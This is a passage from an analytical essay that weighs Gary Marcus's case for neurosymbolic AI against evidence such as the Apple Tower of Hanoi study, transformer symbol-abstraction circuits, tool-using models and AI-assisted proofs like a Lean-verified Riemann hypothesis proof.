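| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a problem is the test closest to Marcus's argument, because a template is a relation between variables. The small models lost several points on it, but GPT-4o lost almost nothing. Even the small models' losses are open to doubt, since Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the statistical test that one group of critics prefers.

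The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. Some models still made the mistake after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the clause. But the kiwi answer is odd evidence for a missing rule, because o1-mini attached the right numbers to the right days, doubled the right one, and then did a subtraction the problem didn't call for. It treated an irrelevant detail as relevant, perhaps because school problems seldom include such details.

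Marcus saw a repeat of Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with distracting sentences. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* he wrote that there was no way to "build reliable agents on this foundation". By 2026 he was calling Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, "genuinely impressive", though he added in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that it still made plenty of mistakes and couldn't be trusted.

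### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One rule solves it for any number of discs: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

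In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared the first two with versions that answer without the extra steps. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The researchers accepted any legal solution, even if it was longer than necessary.

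On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, both scored about zero. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left.

Claude was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. It sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. It did worse on River Crossing, which involves ferrying pairs of people in a small boat. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, and Claude went wrong at about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, familiarity mattered more than length, and this result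 fits Marcus's argument better than any other in the paper.

In another trial, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve and collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that the models had probably memorized this famous algorithm already, in which case including it in the prompt added no new information. The researchers then repeated the trial with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to work through dead ends. The Hanoi trial is more informative, and it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, whether or not they knew the method.

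### "A knockout blow" and the replies

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* Marcus wrote that the Apple paper "echoes and amplifies" the argument he had been making since 1998. He concluded that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms", and noted that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by computer in 1957. He conceded that many people also get the eight-disc version wrong, but replied that people invented computers to avoid such mistakes. He argued that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that forgetting is no excuse for errors by a machine with gigabytes of memory.

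That is a good reason not to trust a language model on its own with a long calculation. But it departs from the standard in Marcus's original argument, which treated people as the example of rule-following because they could say *blicketing* and copy 1111. If a person can know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still make mistakes with eight discs, then a language model's mistakes with eight discs don't show that it lacks the rule.

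The most widely shared reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Alex Lawsen had Claude Opus write. Marcus reported in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it had started as a joke and contained mathematical errors. But some of its complaints were sound, including that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had used impossible puzzles, because six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three. They dropped those puzzles from a revised version and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

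Another complaint was that the models ran out of tokens to write the answer. Whether they did depends on the number of discs in the tower. A limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 250 tokens per move with eight discs, which is ample, as Marcus rightly said in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. With twelve discs it allows about 15 per move, and the prompt required models to list all the moves both while reasoning and in the answer. With fifteen discs it allows fewer than two per move, so a full list is impossible. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than twelve discs.

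Others attributed the failures to chance, since language models usually pick each word partly at random and one bad pick can spoil a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It did slightly worse, failing at eight discs, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with the ordinary setting.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that would solve the puzzle, instead of listing the moves. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, Claude, Gemini and o3 could handle fifteen discs this way. Marcus called success with code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. He and the Apple team both compared using code to a student wanting to use software in a calculus exam, which would give the right answer without testing the student's understanding.

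The comparison is only partly fair. A recursive Tower of Hanoi program contains the rule for any number of discs, so a student who wrote one from scratch would have shown the understanding in question. But such programs are all over the web, and a model may have reproduced one, so a newly invented puzzle would be a better test.

Marcus accepted that larger models might do better, but complained that nobody could tell in advance how large a model a given problem required. He dismissed the objection that the Apple paper's first author was an intern. The programmer Simon Willison disagreed with Marcus in a different way, writing that he didn't care whether language models would lead to general intelligence, only whether they were useful now (in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper*, 2025).

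### Does a steep fall mean a missing rule?

Marcus reads Claude's score as just under 80% with seven discs and almost zero with eight. A simple calculation, which is not in the Apple paper or in his article, shows how surprising that is. Suppose that Claude knew the rule and made each move correctly with the same probability *p*, whatever the size of the tower. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, so

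p¹²⁷ = 0.80, which gives p ≈ 0.9982

p²⁵⁵ = 0.80^(255/127) ≈ 0.64

A solver that made an error about once in 570 moves should therefore have solved the eight-disc puzzle 64% of the time. If its success rate with seven discs were 70% instead of 80%, the predicted rate with eight would still be 49%. Claude's score was near zero over 25 attempts, which is too far below either prediction to be explained by chance.

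On the eight-disc puzzle, Claude typically went wrong by move 50. The first 127 moves of the shortest solution are the seven-disc solution with two pegs swapped, and a solver with a constant error rate would get through all of them about 80% of the time. So Claude was not carrying out one procedure with the same reliability at both sizes, as an ordinary program would.

Claude may still have had a rule, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in long and short answers. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this assumption fits language models badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. They attribute these errors to slight inexactness in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out the earlier words that matter for the next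 one. In a long text full of similar items, the small errors add up in the same direction, and once the total passes a threshold the model writes something wrong.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, *r*, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Because *c* is squared, accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly. If *c* is the number of moves and accuracy is 80% at seven discs, the formula gives 33% at eight. With *q* = 4, the full version gives 17%. Those figures are much closer to what Shojaee and colleagues measured, though still above Claude's score.

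Raju and Netrapalli offer this account as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning". Their formula fitted most of the data well, but it was inaccurate in some cases and failed completely in one. They also assume that the model approximates an ideal program for the task, so a good fit can't prove that it does. Noise alone doesn't explain why models wrote less on harder puzzles. Some of the collapse may have come from models no longer following the procedure and guessing instead.

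### A robot with a planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with purely neural systems on a simulated robot version of the puzzle that used blocks instead of discs. In the hybrid, a conventional planning program works out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks control the robot's arm. The purely neural systems were two fine-tuned versions of π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. One was trained to play the whole game and the other to follow a planner's instructions.

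| Task | Hybrid | π0 playing alone | π0 following a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block tower | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block tower | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of them a complete game, while π0 learned from 300 recordings. Training the hybrid took about one-eightieth as much energy as training π0. Marcus believes the study vindicates the Apple paper.

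The three-block Tower of Hanoi result is weak evidence for Marcus's argument, because a robot that can't reliably grip a block will often fail however well it understands the rules. π0 placed a single block correctly 87% of the time, and the three-block puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at that rate, π0 would solve the puzzle about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to the 34% it scored. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to clumsy movements, and the version with a perfect plan did worst.

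The four-block tower is a better test because neither system had trained on it. Both versions of π0 appeared to follow a memorized routine. They began with the opening move of the three-block game, which is wrong for four blocks, and one did so even when the instruction named the right place.

The comparison was between a hybrid and π0, which is a robot controller, not one of the best language models. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was "purpose-built". The hybrid inferred the rules of stacking from its demonstrations, but unlike π0, it also had labels showing how those demonstrations fitted together. The researchers tested one leading language model, GPT-5, but only as a planner. Given pictures of the start and the goal, it wrote an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. Two small models never wrote a valid plan.

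Learned systems can also do well at the physical Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a robot that learned how the puzzle behaves from recordings of random legal moves, then planned by chaining changes it had observed. It reached 100% task progress on a real four-disc tower.

### Newer models, with and without tools

When *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* came out, readers were already reporting better results in the comments. One said that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and another reported a correct solution for nine. These were single attempts, but they show how quickly a reported failure can become outdated. Small models still made elementary mistakes. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc puzzle, then an illegal one, and continued to move 63, where it incorrectly reported that it had finished,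 although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

In tests in 2026, Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on much longer tasks than Flash or DeepSeek-R1, which are of the same generation. Its accuracy eventually fell too.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of models with and without tools. Models had to predict the next step of synthetic problems of any chosen depth. At a depth of 255, the leading models Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 were almost never right unaided, but they were nearly perfect when they could write and run code. A much smaller reasoning model from the Qwen3 family, with 30 billion parameters, also became nearly perfect with code, so on this test being able to run a program mattered more than size.

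## Learned rules, attached tools and the case for neurosymbolic AI, 2025 to 2026

When a language model writes a program and runs it, the network supplies the rule and ordinary software carries it out. Marcus counts such systems as hybrids and regards their success as a vindication. But researchers using the ABA and ABB patterns from the 1999 infant study have found something very like a rule inside a trained network.

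### Variables inside a language model

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, and brings in the values mainly from the positions that match best.

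Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that handle ABA and ABB in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt had two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third. The tokens were random, so associations between words couldn't help. The model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

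1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" look back from the last token of each example to the earlier token that matches it. They pass on where that token stood instead of what it was. In *cat dog cat* the match is in first place, so the last token gets a label equivalent to "A".
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look at the labels that ended the two examples and predict the same label for the unfinished one.
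3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token in the unfinished example that has this label, and the model outputs it.

To test this account, they copied the activity of selected heads from one prompt into another. In a simplified illustration with one example per prompt, *cat dog cat, sun hat* follows ABA, so the next word is *sun*. *Dog cat cat, hat sun* follows ABB, so the next word is again *sun*. If the heads carry a particular word, copying their activity from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as *sun*. If they carry the label "B", the answer should move towards *hat*, which is wrong for both prompts. The experiment's results matched the second prediction.

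They also switched heads off. As they switched off the heads that mattered most, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to have the same effect. These are good tests, though they covered one model and used only about 20 prompts each.

The circuit meets most of the five requirements Marcus set out in 2001. It separates labels from tokens, ties tokens to labels, represents a pattern of labels, and picks up that pattern from examples. It falls short of the requirement that an operation work for any instance. The model got 5% of the prompts wrong, and the labels kept traces of the particular tokens, which would not happen with a processor's copy instruction.

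Yang and colleagues conclude that their results count against the claim that symbolic machinery has to be innate, but support the older claim that abstract reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing. Marcus can accept both conclusions, since he said in 2022 that a hybrid system still counts as a hybrid if it is learned. But his case for built-in machinery then depends on whether the transformer's design supplied that machinery.

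### Did the design supply it?

There is some reason to think so. Training independence held because each input unit had its own weights. An attention head, like a convolutional network, uses the same weights at every position. It also has a ready-made way to compare two tokens. If their vectors are *x* and *y*, the head's score for the pair is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where W_Q and W_K are the learned weights for queries and keys. Training can set these so that the score is high whenever *x* and *y* are the same, whichever token it is. The networks Marcus studied only added up weighted inputs and never multiplied one input by another. Attention doesn't remove the whole problem, because a token that never occurred in training would still have an untrained vector.

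Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this explanation by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule differently from Llama. Li and Webb replaced the average internal activity for one rule with the average for the other to detect the labels, keeping the tokens the same. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gave the answer the other rule requires.

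| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

Varied data led networks to develop the labels. With few tokens, a network can rely on statistics about individual tokens instead. Some networks did this at first, then developed the labels after much longer training.

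The network's design mattered far less. When Li and Webb removed, one at a time, the transformer features that seemed useful for symbols, the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. They then removed attention, and a plain multilayer network, the type Marcus had called the wrong tool for the job, reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps.

One of their tests closely resembles Marcus's own. During training they restricted some tokens to the A role and others to the B role, then swapped the roles in the test. Restricting every token to one role cut the flip rate from 98% to almost zero. The networks' accuracy depended on the vocabulary. They failed with 100 tokens and two rules, but with 10,000 tokens the plain network extended the rule perfectly to tokens in roles they had never filled. Marcus's network had failed a similar test with *blicket*, even after training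 on the word in other sentences.

The plain network had one advantage over his. It used the same table to turn tokens into vectors at every position and to turn its output back into a token. Each vector had only 64 numbers, so the vectors for 10,000 tokens had to overlap heavily, and overlap had also helped the networks of Brugiapaglia and colleagues. That may be why the plain network succeeded, but nobody yet knows how it implements the rule.

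These results count against the claim that the machinery must be built in, but less strongly against Marcus's argument that built-in structure makes learning efficient. The plain network trained on five million prompts, while the people Marcus asked about 1111 needed four examples, although they also had a lifetime of experience.

### The case for attached programs

Marcus made his fullest positive proposal in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He set out four steps:

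- a hybrid architecture that combines learning with symbol manipulation;
- large stores of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal;
- the ability to reason with that knowledge;
- cognitive models, meaning an up-to-date internal record of things in the world, their properties and their relations.

One example of the knowledge Marcus meant is that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. This holds for any liquid and any bottle, so it is a rule over variables. To show what happens without a cognitive model, he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a story about someone who had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where the clothes were, and it answered "at my mom's house".

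Marcus called the need for internal models his most central claim, and wrote that without them AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2". Current language models easily answer the kind of questions GPT-2 got wrong, so either they have learned internal models or they don't need them. Either possibility weakens the case for supplying the knowledge explicitly, though Marcus can still point to the mistakes they make.

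Marcus thinks the first step has already happened. His main example is Claude Code, in which a language model works inside a harness, an ordinary program that passes it inputs, runs its tools and returns the results. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after the source code leaked, he described a 3,167-line piece of the code with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He called this classical symbolic AI and wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also listed Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that runs programs written by the model, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics.

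The branch count is poor evidence for this. Nearly every large program is full of if-then branches, and a harness around a much weaker model could have just as many. To find out what makes Claude Code good, one would have to vary the model and the harness separately. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* supports Marcus much better, because it compares the same models with and without code.

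The term "neurosymbolic" could also become too broad, covering any model that uses software. A reader who agreed with Marcus pointed out in a comment on his post that GPT-3 already came with a filter that checked text by simple string matching. If such a filter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the language models Marcus had criticized for being purely neural were hybrids too. Marcus had noted in 2020 that virtually all neural networks run on conventional programs.

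Marcus can fairly reply that he hasn't changed the definition to suit the outcome. In his 2020 essay, he already counted Google Search as a hybrid, along with AlphaGo, which plays Go by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. And in 1992 he proposed that children learn the English past tense with a rule for regular verbs and a network-like memory for irregular ones. But if Google Search was already a hybrid in 2020, the field had not been avoiding hybrids as much as he said, and Claude Code is less of a turning point.

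Attached programs differ in what they do for the network. In the robot study by Duggan and colleagues, the symbolic planner worked out the moves, so the rule-following happened outside the network. A code interpreter only executes a rule that the network has written down, and a harness mostly manages files, permissions and tools. Of the three, only the planner clearly supplied an ability to find solutions that the network lacked, although reliable execution is also valuable.

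### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics is a good place to compare the two explanations because a proof has to hold for every case and some systems work without a formal language. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system, AlphaGeometry, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google AI Cracks Gold at Maths Olympiad with Gemini Deep Think* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they needed the problems in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step, and took days to find answers.

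A year later Google DeepMind did better without the translation. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a language model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, for a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, said it had worked "end-to-end in natural language" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*). An OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score (Willison, 2025). OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access.

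One of the systems Marcus cites as vindication was replaced within a year by one that needed no formal language. The Google result doesn't entirely rule out symbolic help, because a model can read and write ordinary English and still run a program in between. Deep Think also explores several solutions in parallel, and Marcus might count the software that manages those attempts as symbolic. OpenAI's result is clearer evidence that a network can produce difficult general proofs by itself.

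### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

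Two days after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave the network only part of the credit. He wrote that AI could not have done it without Alpöge's guidance, and that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds or thousands of people. He doubted that the success would carry over to medicine or business, because few other fields have anything similar. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

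He is right about the guidance. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a case where they might apply. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reported that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need its human guide's expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) guessed that Alpöge's success came partly from skill and partly from better models and more computing power.

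But Alpöge also describes Claude as more than an assistant, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested a crucial step in the construction and handled advanced areas in which he says he has little mastery. For some parts of the argument, he was paraphrasing Claude's summary. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he also made the unflattering admission that he didn't yet understand much of his own proof.

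Even his starting point came partly from AI. The timeline he published begins on 6 October with an argument announced by OpenAI and ends on 16 November (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That OpenAI release contained 372 results on open problems, and the company said that almost all had come from a single agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Expert guidance may have been necessary for the Riemann hypothesis, but not for research mathematics in general. The need for a human guide limits how independently AI can work, but it doesn't show whether the network can follow rules.

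Lean is more relevant to Marcus's argument. He calls it a "solving system", which overstates its role. It checks proofs and automates some routine steps, but Claude and Alpöge had to find the argument. Checking was still essential at this length, because errors build up as in the proof by Dziri and colleagues. A writer who made independent errors at a rate of one line in a million would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of getting all 17 million lines right. With a checker, the writer can find each bad line and replace it. This is a strong example of what Marcus has long recommended, using a symbolic program to guarantee the correctness of what a neural network proposes.

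The proof is also evidence about the network. To use a general theorem in Lean, a prover has to substitute particular expressions for its variables and satisfy all its conditions. Claude did this correctly an enormous number of times in an argument nobody had written before. We don't know how many failed attempts Lean rejected, so we can't judge from the finished proof how reliable Claude is without Lean.

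OpenAI's October results depended less on formal checking. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published Lean versions of many proofs and promised to add more as it obtained them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean version. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which shows why formal checking was useful. The model had tried about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results.

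Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue was a symbolic program that could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model. Marcus also complained that the proof was equivalent to 250,000 pages and had yielded no new techniques that he had heard of. Two days was too soon to judge the techniques, and mathematicians had already worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

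On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary.

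### LeCun and Sutton

LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but he doesn't want to add symbols to them. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which are networks that learn, largely from video and other sensory data, to predict how a situation will change. A system can then use these predictions to plan by comparing the likely results of its actions. World models resemble the cognitive models in Marcus's fourth step, but LeCun wants the network to learn its own representations, for much the same reasons he and Browning gave in 2022.

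Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), disagrees with Marcus even more about what to build into AI systems. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed-ended, unlike common sense.

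In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton also criticized language models because they learn by imitating what people write rather than from the consequences of their own actions. Marcus welcomed him as an ally. Both think language models alone are not enough, but Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning from its own experience, without the hand-built knowledge that Marcus wants to include.
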